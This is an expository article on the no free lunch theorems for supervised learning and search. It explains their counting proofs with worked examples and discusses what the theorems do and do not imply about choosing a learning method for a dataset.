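# The No Free Lunch Theorems and Whether One Can Know in Advance That a Learning Method Suits a Dataset

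## Learning from examples and what "in advance" can mean

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results about machine learning, the field that builds programs that work out rules from examples. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave the founding result, that all learning methods predict unseen cases equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. A year later, David Wolpert and William Macready added a counterpart for methods that search for the best solution among many. People cite both results in arguments over whether anyone can know, before training a standard method, that it suits a particular set of data.

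Suppose a phone company has a table with one row per past customer. The columns give age, contract type, monthly bill and whether the customer left. The company wants to predict who will leave next, and it would rather use an existing method than design one. It has many to choose from. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. Neural networks are another option, and so are "tabular foundation models" such as TabPFN, a network already trained on millions of synthetic tables. *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026) compares twelve such methods on irrigation data alone.

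A method's reputation doesn't settle the choice. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran all three families with default settings and compared the best score from each. On the 1,815 tables small enough for TabPFN, boosted trees came first on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Trying everything takes a lot of computing. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on 51 tables, with up to 201 settings per method and up to an hour for each setting on each split of the data. This took about 15 years of computing time, spread over many machines. One user with one table needs far less, but 201 settings at an hour each would still take more than eight days for a single method.

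### The parts of a learning problem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate the parts of a learning problem. Before tasting a bowl, the eater can check whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three attributes are the input, and the verdict, tasty or not, is the label. Since each attribute has two values, there are eight possible inputs, and the target function assigns the true label to each. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. A learning method, or learner, takes some bowls with their verdicts (the training data) and returns a rule that labels any bowl.

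In the phone company's table, the input doesn't determine the label, since two customers with identical rows may behave differently. Theorists therefore model the data as coming from a source that produces input–label pairs with fixed probabilities. They usually assume that the examples are independent draws from this source and that future cases will come from it too. A rule's risk is its expected error on a new draw.

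The assumption is strong. Erickson and colleagues restricted their benchmark to tables for which a random split into training and test rows makes sense, which excluded data with time trends or shifts between groups. Scientists often knowingly break the assumption by training on cheap simulations and then applying the rule to real measurements. As a rough check, Carbone (2022), in *When not to use machine learning*, suggests mixing the two sets of data, drawing items at random, and seeing whether you can tell which set each came from. If you easily can, the rule will probably fail in use. Even if you can't, it may still fail, because changes to an image too small for a person to notice can cause errors in an otherwise accurate model.

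Practitioners can't observe the risk directly, so they estimate it by holding some labelled examples back from training and counting the rule's mistakes on them. They usually hold back two sets. They check the validation data repeatedly while adjusting settings, and they leave the test data until the end, because a rule picked for its score on certain examples will look better on those examples than it really is. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset by cutting it into, say, eight parts, training eight times with a different part left out each time, and averaging the errors on the left-out parts.

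Risk reflects both recall of cases in the training data and generalisation to cases outside it. The no free lunch literature treats these abilities separately, as Wolpert (2021) does in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight kinds of oatmeal and remembers the verdict on each. If all eight kinds turn up equally often and each always tastes the same, they can judge 75% of future bowls correctly from memory alone. Off-training-set error counts mistakes only on the other two kinds. In a table with many columns, hardly any row recurs, so recall counts for little.

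### Fitting too closely and too loosely

Every learner picks its rule from a set of candidates called its hypothesis class. If the class is too poor, the learner underfits, meaning that no candidate comes close to the truth and the chosen rule does badly even on the training data. If the class is too rich, the learner may overfit, matching the training examples closely but failing on new ones. Carbone illustrates this with a curve fitted to scattered points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point but swings wildly in between, while a straight line misses any bend. Practitioners can tell which problem they have by comparing the error on the training data with the error on held-out data. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) advises training longer or using a bigger network when the training error is large, and identifies a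 small training error with a large held-out error as overfitting.

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple bent function; the units of one layer feed the next. The weights start out random. Training needs a loss function, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which records for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

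new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

and does this again, often many thousands of times. Computing the loss over all the data at every step would cost too much, so in practice each step uses a small random batch, which is why the usual name is stochastic gradient descent. Nothing in the procedure mentions new cases. It only pushes down the error on the training data. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) picks out the surprise here: these networks often have enough weights to overfit, and they often generalise well all the same. So the size of the hypothesis class can't be what reassures anyone who trains a large network.

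### Two rules that fit the same examples

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of choosing between candidates that fit the data equally well. The inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19 the way a clock wraps at 12. The training data map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict the output for 0.

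Most people guess 0, by the rule f₁(x) = x. But consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

At each of the three training inputs one bracket is zero, so the product is zero and f₂ agrees with f₁. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so the two rules fit every example but disagree about the new case. Of all the functions on these 19 numbers, 19¹⁶ match the three examples, and exactly 19¹⁵ of those give each possible answer at 0. The examples alone therefore give no reason to prefer any answer.

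Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. Here it is the preference for f₁. Inductive bias may come from the hypothesis class, the order in which a learner tries rules, or the path gradient descent takes from its starting weights. The term is neutral, since a learner needs some bias to choose an answer at 0.

One natural argument for f₁, that it belongs to a small class and small classes rarely overfit, also supports f₂. There are only 361 straight-line rules of the form ax + b in this arithmetic, and f₁ is the only one that fits the examples. The class of all cubic rules gives no guidance at 0, because nineteen of its 130,321 members fit the examples, one for each possible answer there. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that f₂ is also the only fitting member of a class of 361, the rules x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Someone who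 starts from that class ends up as firmly committed to 9 as the rest of us are to 0. The class looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues built it after seeing the data, but if f₂ were the truth, it would be the right class to have and the straight lines would underfit. Preferring low-degree formulas isn't safe in general either, since it does terribly on "round down to the nearest ten", a rule anybody would call simple.

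### Three stages and three strengths of answer

There are three stages at which someone can ask whether a method will work on their data. Before seeing any data, they know the method but nothing about their data table. Once they have the table but before training, they can count its rows, measure how skewed its columns are, or run a more complex computation on it, all without training the full learner. After trial runs, they have trained the method on part of the table, perhaps with a smaller training budget, and have seen its errors on the rest.

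The answer can also be stronger or weaker. A proof is the strongest kind, but it is only as good as its assumptions. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, call the question of which data suit deep learning "a fundamental open problem" and prove one piece of it. They show that a certain kind of network, in which each unit combines neighbouring parts of the input, can predict accurately if and only if the source of the data has low "entanglement", a measure borrowed from quantum physics of how strongly some stretches of the input depend on the rest. This unusually sharp result shows that good weights exist, but not whether gradient descent will find them.

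A certificate is a claim computed from data by a method that has at most a small, preset probability of producing a false claim. If the phone company's rule makes mistakes on 8% of 10,000 held-out rows, Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality puts the risk between about 6.6% and 9.4%. Ranges calculated this way miss the true risk at most one time in twenty, provided the rows are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the rule will be used on.

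A forecast is weaker still, since it is based on how a method did on other datasets. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the tables where TabPFN won had about 2,800 rows on average, and those where neural networks won had about 8,300. Betting on TabPFN for a table of 2,000 rows is therefore sensible, but nobody can guarantee an error rate for that bet without also assuming that the new table resembles the old ones in the way that matters.

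How early a claim can be made and how strong it is vary separately. Someone willing to assume enough about the source of the data can prove a claim before seeing any data. Even after trial runs, the company has only a certificate about its risk, because the held-out rows might have been an unlucky draw.

Much of the dispute over the theorems comes from mixing up these meanings of "in advance". One person says that nobody can know in advance whether a neural network will work, meaning that no proof is possible without assumptions before seeing any data. Another replies that neural networks work all the time, which is a forecast and doesn't contradict the first claim. Research papers also confuse different claims. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their three-way near-tie "underscores" the no free lunch theorem, but the theorem concerns an even average over all possible target functions and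 would be just as true if boosted trees had won on all 1,815 tables. Carbone uses the theorem's name for a different point, a warning that models trained on data fail outside the region their data and prior information cover.

### Hume's problem

This question goes back to David Hume's problem of induction, from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). We expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because past loaves have. This inference seems to need the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that logic alone can't establish the principle, since the course of nature could change without contradiction, and that experience can't either, since any argument from experience already relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that scholars still disagree about whether Hume meant that such inferences are unjustified or only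 that reason doesn't produce them.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the theorems as, loosely speaking, a formal version of this old worry. The problem remains even if nature never changes. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, a single fixed distribution produces both the training data and the test cases, yet on an even average over all such distributions, every learner does only as well as coin-flipping on inputs it hasn't seen. Wolpert gives the example of two universes, each with unchanging laws, that can yield exactly the same experimental results so far and differ on the experiments nobody has run. Similarly, even if the kitchen never changes its recipe, an oatmeal eater who has tried six kinds of bowl could still reach any of four combinations of verdicts on the remaining two, all consistent with the bowls eaten so far.

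## The theorem for supervised learning

Supervised learning means learning from labelled examples, as the oatmeal eater and the phone company do. The simplest no free lunch theorem for it can be proved by counting alone. With n possible inputs and two labels, 0 and 1, there are 2ⁿ target functions. The training inputs are any m of the n inputs, where m < n, and are the same for every target function. For each target function, the learner receives the training inputs with their true labels and returns a rule that labels all n inputs. Its off-training-set error is the share of the n − m unseen inputs that this rule labels wrongly. The theorem is that every learner's off-training-set error, averaged over all 2ⁿ equally weighted target functions, is exactly 1/2.

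The proof pairs each target function with the one that differs from it only in the label at a fixed unseen input x. Both functions in a pair give the training inputs the same labels, so the learner receives the same data from both and makes the same prediction at x. That prediction is right for one function and wrong for the other, so the learner is wrong at x for exactly half of all target functions. The same is true at every other unseen input, so the learner's error rate over the unseen inputs, averaged over all target functions, is also one half. If training involves random choices, the argument applies separately to each possible sequence of choices.

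The proof assumes nothing about how the learner works, so it covers a deep neural network, a rule that always answers 0, and a learner that gets every training example wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues note that how well a method fits the data makes no difference, because no method can tell apart target functions that produce the same training labels. Wolpert had made a related point in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, arguing that reasoning alone can't establish a connection between fitting the training set and doing well outside it.

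### Eight bowls, six tasted

Suppose the eater has tried six of the eight kinds of oatmeal and found them all not tasty (N). The last two could both be N, both be tasty (T), or be one of each. The table compares three ways of predicting them: expect more of the same, expect the opposite, or expect one of each in a particular order.

| Truth for the two untasted kinds | Predict N, N | Predict T, T | Predict N, T |
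|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| T, N | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average error | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every column contains one 0, two halves and one 1, in a different order. The same is true for each of the 64 possible combinations of the first six verdicts. So any learner gets both remaining bowls right on 64 of the 256 target functions, one right on 128 and neither right on 64.

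This result is stronger than a tie between averages, because the whole distribution of errors is the same for every learner. With k unseen inputs, the number of completions of the target function on which a learner makes exactly j mistakes is the number of ways to choose j things from k. Across all completions, its mistakes are therefore distributed like heads in k tosses of a fair coin. With 100 unseen inputs, any learner makes 40 or fewer mistakes on just under 3% of the completions, and learners differ only in which completions those are.

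Sterkenburg and Grünwald give another version, in which the eater gets one bowl a day and guesses each morning whether it will be tasty, knowing only whether the earlier bowls were. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, since a learner needs a guess for each of seven situations: no history yet, two possible first days, and four possible pairs of days. Each learner makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one. This is because a learner's pattern of right and wrong guesses is different for every history, so each of the eight possible patterns occurs once.

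With more labels the error is higher. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that with k labels every learner's average error is (k − 1)/k. For handwritten digits that is 90%, the same as guessing at random. They attribute this to the even weighting: if all target functions are equally likely, an unseen input is equally likely to have any of the k labels, whatever the training data were. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point using a Bayesian statistician, who starts with a weight on each hypothesis and adjusts the weights as data come in. A statistician who starts with equal weights on all kⁿ functions ends up with equal weights on the kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions that fit the data, and so considers every label equally likely for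 any new input.

### What Wolpert and Schaffer averaged over

In the simple version, each input determines its label. Wolpert's 1996 theorem also covers noisy labels, such as the phone company's, where the same input can have different labels. A problem then gives each input a probability of being tasty, say 70% for a hot, bright bowl with no smell. The uniform average is over all such problems, with each input's probability spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the probability of "tasty" is p, then predicting "tasty" is wrong with probability 1 − p and predicting "not tasty" is wrong with probability p. Since p averages 1/2, both predictions are wrong half the time on average. Some of that error comes from the noise itself, because even an eater who knew every probability exactly would mislabel a quarter of the bowls on average.

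The theorem averages only over the possible links between inputs and labels. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, both Wolpert and Schaffer allow the inputs to occur with any frequencies, so the result still holds if the kitchen serves hot oatmeal nine days in ten. The theorem therefore applies even to someone who knows a lot about which rows a table will contain but nothing about how the labels depend on them.

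Wolpert's framework keeps the world and the learner apart. Write d for the training data, f for a target function and h for a rule the learner might return. Then

expected error = the sum, over all f and h, of P(f | d) × P(h | d) × (error of h on f),

where P(f | d) is the probability that f is the true target given the data, and P(h | d) is the probability that the learner returns h. Take the eater with six bad bowls again, and suppose that the remaining two are both bad with probability 0.7, while the other three possibilities have probability 0.1 each. Predicting N, N then has an expected error of 0.2, predicting T, T has 0.8, and a mixed prediction has 0.5. The learner that expects more of the same does well because its guesses line up with the probabilities. Put the 0.7 on T, T and the figures for N, N and T, T change places.

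That swap works in general, and it proves the form of the result that Wolpert stressed in 1996, which is that for any two learners A and B, there are "as many" targets on which A has the lower off-training-set error as targets on which B does. With the training inputs fixed, each target function has a mirror image with the same labels on the seen inputs and the opposite labels on all the unseen ones. Both targets give the learners the same data, so a learner with error e on the original has error 1 − e on the mirror image, and whenever A beats B on one, B beats A on the other. The same argument applies if the targets have unequal probabilities instead of being averaged uniformly. Moving each target's probability to its mirror image gives a second set of probabilities under which the learners change places, so Wolpert counts as many of these sets in favour of A as in favour of B.

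His own example was cross-validation against "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate method with the *largest* cross-validation error. Both turn labelled examples into a rule, so both are learners and the theorem applies to them. For the same reason, the theorem holds at all three stages when someone might ask whether a method suits their data. Trial runs only label some more inputs, and the pairing argument still applies to the remaining ones.

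Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, had stated the result using a score equal to a learner's accuracy on unseen inputs minus the 1/2 that guessing would achieve. In the table above, predicting N, N scores +1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2. Any learner's scores sum to zero over all the targets, so good performance on some problems comes with equally bad performance on others. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply from 1995, accepts the law but objects that summing scores without regard to how often each target occurs is relevant only in "a uniformly random universe".

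For a fixed set of training inputs, the proof needs only that the two members of each pair have the same weight, not that all targets do. If every target in which the six tasted bowls are bad had a thousand times more weight, the learners would still tie on the other two bowls. Uneven weights therefore aren't enough to separate learners; the seen labels have to carry information about the unseen ones. Lattimore and Hutter show that giving more weight to targets with short descriptions does separate learners, though the advantage guaranteed by their first result may be small.

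### Why seen inputs don't count

The tie breaks on the ordinary risk, which counts recall too. Suppose that all n inputs turn up equally often, the labels are free of noise and the training data cover m different inputs. A learner that stores the labels it has seen has an average error, over all target functions, of

1/2 × (1 − m/n).

For the oatmeal eater, that is 25% after four kinds, 12.5% after six, and 6.25% after seven. A learner that ignores its data stays at 50%.

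In a wide table, where rows rarely recur, the risk and the off-training-set error are nearly equal. With 30 yes/no columns there are over a billion possible rows, and 10,000 examples cover fewer than one in 100,000 of them. If all rows are equally likely, the formula gives 49.9995%. Wolpert argued in 2020 that, however large the domain, it is wrong to infer from this that a result about ordinary risk carries over to unseen inputs. For example, if learner A stores the training labels and learner B makes the same predictions except that it reverses the label of every training row, A has a lower risk than B on every target function but is no better on any unseen input, because its whole lead comes from the 10,000 stored rows.

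According to Wolpert's 1996 paper, even if a learner uses a hypothesis class with a small VC dimension and makes few mistakes on a large training set, one can't conclude that its off-training-set error is probably small. The VC dimension measures the richness of a class by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Under the uniform average, every label is a coin toss, so a class with a small VC dimension will hardly ever fit a large training set. When it does, the fit is luck, and the error on new inputs still averages 1/2. A good fit is evidence of low error on new inputs only if luck is the less likely explanation, and under the uniform average luck is the only explanation.

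Most of learning theory nonetheless uses the ordinary risk, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think off-training-set error is clearly the better measure when labels are noisy. With noisy labels, there is still something to learn about inputs already in the data. For example, tasting a kind of bowl once doesn't settle how it will taste next time. If its chance of being tasty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, someone who repeats the verdict from a single tasting will be wrong about the next bowl of that kind a third of the time, compared with half the time for a kind they haven't tasted.

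### When the size of a mistake matters

The proofs so far use zero-one loss, which counts each prediction as either right or wrong. When some mistakes are worse than others, learning methods can stop tying. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, sets out which losses preserve the tie. The full theorem needs a "homogeneous" loss, meaning that the same number of labels produce each possible size of loss, whatever the prediction. Zero-one loss is homogeneous because every prediction matches exactly one label and misses all the others.

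A weaker version needs only that, for every prediction, the losses over all possible labels add up to the same total. Suppose the eater gives a probability p that a bowl is tasty, and the loss is the distance between p and the outcome (1 for tasty, 0 for not). The loss is 1 − p if the bowl is tasty and p if it isn't, so the two add up to 1 for every p. All learners then have the same average loss, but the spread of their losses can differ. An eater who always answers 0.5 always loses 0.5, while one who answers only 0 or 1 sometimes loses nothing and sometimes loses 1.

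If the error is the squared distance between the answer and the truth, an answer of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 either way. An answer of 0 or 1 has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5, so the cautious eater does better. The effect is stronger for scores on a scale. If the eater has to predict a rating from 0 to 10, and all eleven ratings are equally likely, always guessing 5 gives an average squared error of 10, and always guessing 0 gives 35. Even without squaring, a guess of 5 is closer on average (2.7 points off, against 5).

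Unequal costs have a similar effect with only two labels. Suppose a phone company loses 5 units of money when it fails to spot a customer who is about to leave, and 1 unit when it makes an unnecessary offer to one who would have stayed. On the uniform average, predicting "leaves" for everybody costs 0.5 units per customer, and predicting "stays" for everybody costs 2.5.

So some differences between learners hold before any data is seen, and Wolpert (1996) devoted a second paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, to them. The differences described here are little help in learning from data, though. On the uniform average, every label remains equally likely at an unseen input after any amount of training data, so the best learner ignores its examples and makes the same prediction before and after training, such as guessing 5 or making everybody an offer.

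### A failure for every learner

Textbooks often use the name "no free lunch" for a different theorem, which does not average over target functions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove it for binary classification and a learner that gets m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a data distribution that some rule classifies without error, but on which the learner, with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training examples, returns a rule with a risk of at least 1/8. This is the ordinary risk, which includes inputs seen in training.

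Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory Lecture 4*, has a proof that takes about a page. In outline:

1. Choose 2m inputs, let the source draw only from these, with equal probability, and toss a fair coin for the label of each.
2. The training examples cover at most m of the 2m inputs, so a fresh draw lands on an unseen input with probability at least 1/2.
3. On an unseen input the learner has no information about the coin, so it's wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
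4. That figure is an average over all the ways the coins could have fallen. An average of at least 1/4 requires at least one case at 1/4 or above. Fix the coins in that position, and the result is a target function that is hard for this learner.

The numbers 1/7 and 1/8 come from the lower bound of 1/4 on the average risk. If the risk were at least 1/8 with a probability of less than 1/7, the average would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, even if the risk were 1 in all those cases.

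The theorem guarantees only a one-in-seven chance of an error of at least 12.5%, so Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's informal summary, that the learner is "likely" to have a large risk, seems to go further than the theorem. The constants are weak because the theorem also covers learners that have seen nearly half the domain. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David raise the bound on the expected risk from 1/4 to 1/2 − 1/(2k) when there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, which is 45% for k = 10. The probability of a large risk also rises when the domain is much larger than the training set. If a learner sees 100 examples from a domain of 10,000 inputs with coin-toss labels, at least 9,900 inputs remain unseen, and it makes about 4,950 mistakes on them, give or take 50. Fewer than 4,500 would be a deviation nine times the typical size. So there is some target function on which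 this learner has a risk of at least 45% for practically every training set it could draw.

In lecture notes on the theorem, *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2023) stresses that the source on which a learner fails depends on both the learner and the number of examples. No single source makes every learner fail, because a trivial learner that always returns the right rule for that source does perfectly. A less trivial learner could also succeed if it had narrowed the possibilities in advance to 38,000 rules, including the true one. It could then pick any of those rules that fits 100 examples and have a risk below 1/8 with probability at least 6/7. On an infinite domain, more data doesn't remove the problem, because for any number of examples there is another source that needs more.

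*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the textbook theorem with the same constants. Other work has changed the theorem's assumptions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves limits on language models using a version for any number of labels, with a tighter bound than the textbook's for three or more. The bound improves because, in step 3 of the proof, a guess about an unseen input is more likely to be wrong when there are more labels. With ten labels, the guess is wrong nine times in ten, and the expected risk is at least 45%.

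*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) deals with the assumption in step 1 that the source draws evenly from many inputs. Even draws are the worst case. If the kitchen serves one kind of bowl nine days in ten, and each kind always tastes the same, then an eater who has tasted that bowl can be wrong on at most one day in ten. The paper uses Rényi entropy to measure how evenly a source spreads its draws. This entropy is low when a few inputs account for most of the draws. When it is capped, the original theorem no longer holds, and the paper proves a modified one.

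The average theorem implies a worst-case one. If a learner's off-training-set error averages 1/2, then it must be 1/2 or more on some target, and a learner that always returns that target makes no mistakes there. The worst-case theorem doesn't imply the average one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences of yes/no outcomes by computer. For some standards of success, every computable predictor can be matched with another predictor that succeeds wherever it does and in further cases as well. Every predictor still fails somewhere, as in the textbook theorem, but some are much better than others.

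### What the theorems prove and what they don't

The proofs establish two claims:

- Under zero-one loss, and with equal weight on every target function, all learners have the same average off-training-set error. In the noise-free version with a fixed set of training inputs, each learner also has the same number of targets at each level of error.
- For every learner, and every number of examples below half the number of possible inputs, there is a source on which the learner has at least a fixed chance of doing badly, although some rule is perfect there.

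Several claims that people attach to the theorems don't follow from them:

- That a method will do badly on a particular dataset. A dataset comes from one source, and on one target function a learner's off-training-set error can be anything from 0 to 1.
- That no learner can be reliable on a restricted set of problems. If a kitchen makes either all its bowls tasty or none of them, then one tasting is enough. An eater who repeats the first verdict is never wrong about the rest, and one who reverses it always is.
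- That methods tie in practice. Wolpert explicitly disclaimed this in 1996. Sutherland adds that the world isn't uniformly random and that experience shows some hypothesis classes to work better than others. Whether experience can justify expecting the same of the next dataset is a further question, which the counting doesn't touch.
- That real problems are spread evenly over all target functions. In 2020 Wolpert described the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods and proving results about uneven distributions, and denied that the theorems recommend believing in it.

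## The theorem for search and optimisation

A supervised learner labels new cases using the examples it is given, whereas a search method chooses which cases to look at, one after another, and succeeds if it finds a good one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where the aim is to find the mixture of chemicals that gives patients the best chance of recovery, and every experiment costs money. In what follows, each candidate is a point, a function gives every point a value, and the only way to learn a value is to try the point.

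Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume finitely many points and finitely many values, which is always the case on a digital computer. A search method is a rule that picks an untried point based on the points tried so far and their values. The measure of success can be anything that depends only on the sequence of values seen, such as the highest value in the first ten tries, so computing time doesn't count. This definition of a search method covers evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and recombine the best points so far, but not branch and bound, which evaluates partial solutions and drops all the candidates that begin with a bad one.

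With N points and K values there are Kᴺ functions. The theorem is that for every search method and every sequence of m values, exactly Kᴺ⁻ᵐ functions make the method see that sequence. The number is the same for all methods, so on an even average over all functions they do equally well. The proof goes one try at a time:

1. Before the first try the method has seen nothing, so it starts at the same point whatever the function. Each possible value occurs there in Kᴺ⁻¹ functions.
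2. Suppose that a certain sequence of m values belongs to Kᴺ⁻ᵐ functions. All of them led the method through the same m points, because each choice depended only on values that they share. They agree at those points, and between them they have every combination of values at the others.
3. The next point is one of the others, and it is the same for all these functions. Each value occurs there in one function out of K, which leaves Kᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹.

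As with learners, the argument also covers methods that make random choices.

### Three points and eight functions

Suppose there are three points, A, B and C, each with the value 0 or 1, and the goal is to find a 1. Every value found before the first 1 is a 0, so every search method amounts to checking the points in one of six fixed orders. The table compares two of these orders.

| Values at A, B, C | Tries needed, order A, B, C | Tries needed, order C, B, A |
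|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find a 1 on the first try for four functions, within two tries for six, and within three tries for seven. The other four orders have the same totals.

Hill climbing moves from the current point to its highest neighbour, and hill descending moves to the lowest. Averaged over all functions, climbing finds high values no faster than descending, because a high value at one point carries no information about the points next to it. Wolpert and Macready point out that most people would expect climbing to be faster.

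Two searches with the same average performance over all functions can still differ when compared one function at a time. Wolpert and Macready construct two searches for functions on three points with three possible values, and give each search a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the pair of values it finds in two tries. One search beats the other by 2 on at least one function and never loses by 2 on any. Because their averages are equal, it must lose by 1 more often than it wins by 1.

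They also ask whether good results so far are a reason to stay with a method. Suppose someone runs two searches on the same function, then continues with whichever has found the better value. On any function, this does no better than continuing with the worse one, averaged over all pairs of methods that would have produced the same results up to then. A method is in effect a long list of instructions, one for each possible history. The results so far depend only on the instructions already used, and the unused ones could be anything. But the methods people actually write aren't arbitrary lists, so this average is as artificial as the one over all functions.

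### Closure under permutation

In practice, a method only needs to work on some functions. In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved a sharper theorem that covers smaller sets of functions. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods do equally well on average under every measure of success exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if reshuffling any of its functions' values among the points always gives a function in the set. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, starts from this theorem.

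The three functions with exactly one 1 form a closed set. Each order of trying the points finds the 1 on the first try for one function, on the second for another and on the third for the last, an average of two tries. Removing the function whose 1 is at C leaves a set that is not closed, because reshuffling the values could put the 1 at C. The order then matters, since A, B, C needs 1.5 tries on average and C, A, B needs 2.5.

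All searches tie on closed sets by the same counting as before. Whatever values a search has found, the remaining values occur in every arrangement over the remaining points equally often. For the converse, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* compares two fixed search orders. If the set contains the function 1, 0, 0 but not its reshuffling 0, 0, 1, the order A, B, C produces the sequence 1, 0, 0 on one function in the set, and the order C, B, A never produces it. A measure that rewards only this sequence therefore gives the two orders different scores.

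That measure is contrived, and under an ordinary one, search methods may still tie on a set that is not closed under permutation. Everitt and colleagues note that when success means the number of tries needed to find the maximum, methods that use the values already seen to choose the next point may differ even though all fixed orders do equally well. For example, suppose the values at A, B and C are 0, 1, 2, or 1, 2, 0, or 2, 0, 1. Any fixed order takes two tries on average to find the 2. A searcher who looks at A first then knows where the 2 is, and needs 5/3 tries on average.

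Igel and Toussaint counted the closed sets. The eight functions on three points fall into four groups, with no 1s, one, two or three. A closed set has to include or exclude each group as a whole, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets altogether. In general the number of non-empty closed sets is

2^C(N + K − 1, N) − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight points and two values there are 511, and their share of all non-empty sets is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (The paper puts it far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

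The count alone is weak evidence, since nobody chooses their problems by picking a set at random. Igel and Toussaint raise this objection and answer it with an argument about neighbouring points. Suppose the points are oven temperatures and the values are scores for a cake. If some functions run from 0 to 10 but scores at neighbouring temperatures never differ by more than 3, the set is open, because reshuffling the temperatures could put a 0 next to a 10 and so produce a function outside the set. Ruling out functions with the largest possible number of local minima also opens a set. They also prove that, when functions have unequal probabilities, methods tie only if any two functions that are reshufflings of each other are equally likely. Any departure from this condition breaks the exact tie, though a small one may make only a small difference.

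Knowing that a set of functions is not closed under permutation isn't enough to choose a method. Wolpert and Macready argue that structure in a class of problems justifies a method only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the method. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener (2002), quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, add that for every function a method handles efficiently, one can construct many related functions on which it does badly. In software engineering, *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026) applies this idea to choosing which optimisers to compare. It sorts them into seven families by what must be true of a problem for the method to make sense, and picks 20 to represent six of the families.

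### Repeats, continuous spaces and simple functions

Real search programs often return to points they have already tried, and according to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) this also takes them outside the theorem. If exactly one of three points has the value 1, a search that picks at random with no memory of earlier picks needs three tries on average to find it, while one that never repeats a point needs two. Wolpert and Macready avoid the problem by counting only distinct tries.

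The assumption of finitely many points has caused more argument. In 2007 Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud concluded that the theorem fails on continuous spaces, such as the real numbers from 0 to 1. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues agree with this conclusion in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014), but found a gap in the proof, where the randomness of the function is mistaken for that of the search method. Their own proof treats the function as random and requires its values to have finite variance. If the function is also measurable, all search methods perform equally well only when it has the same random value at almost all points.

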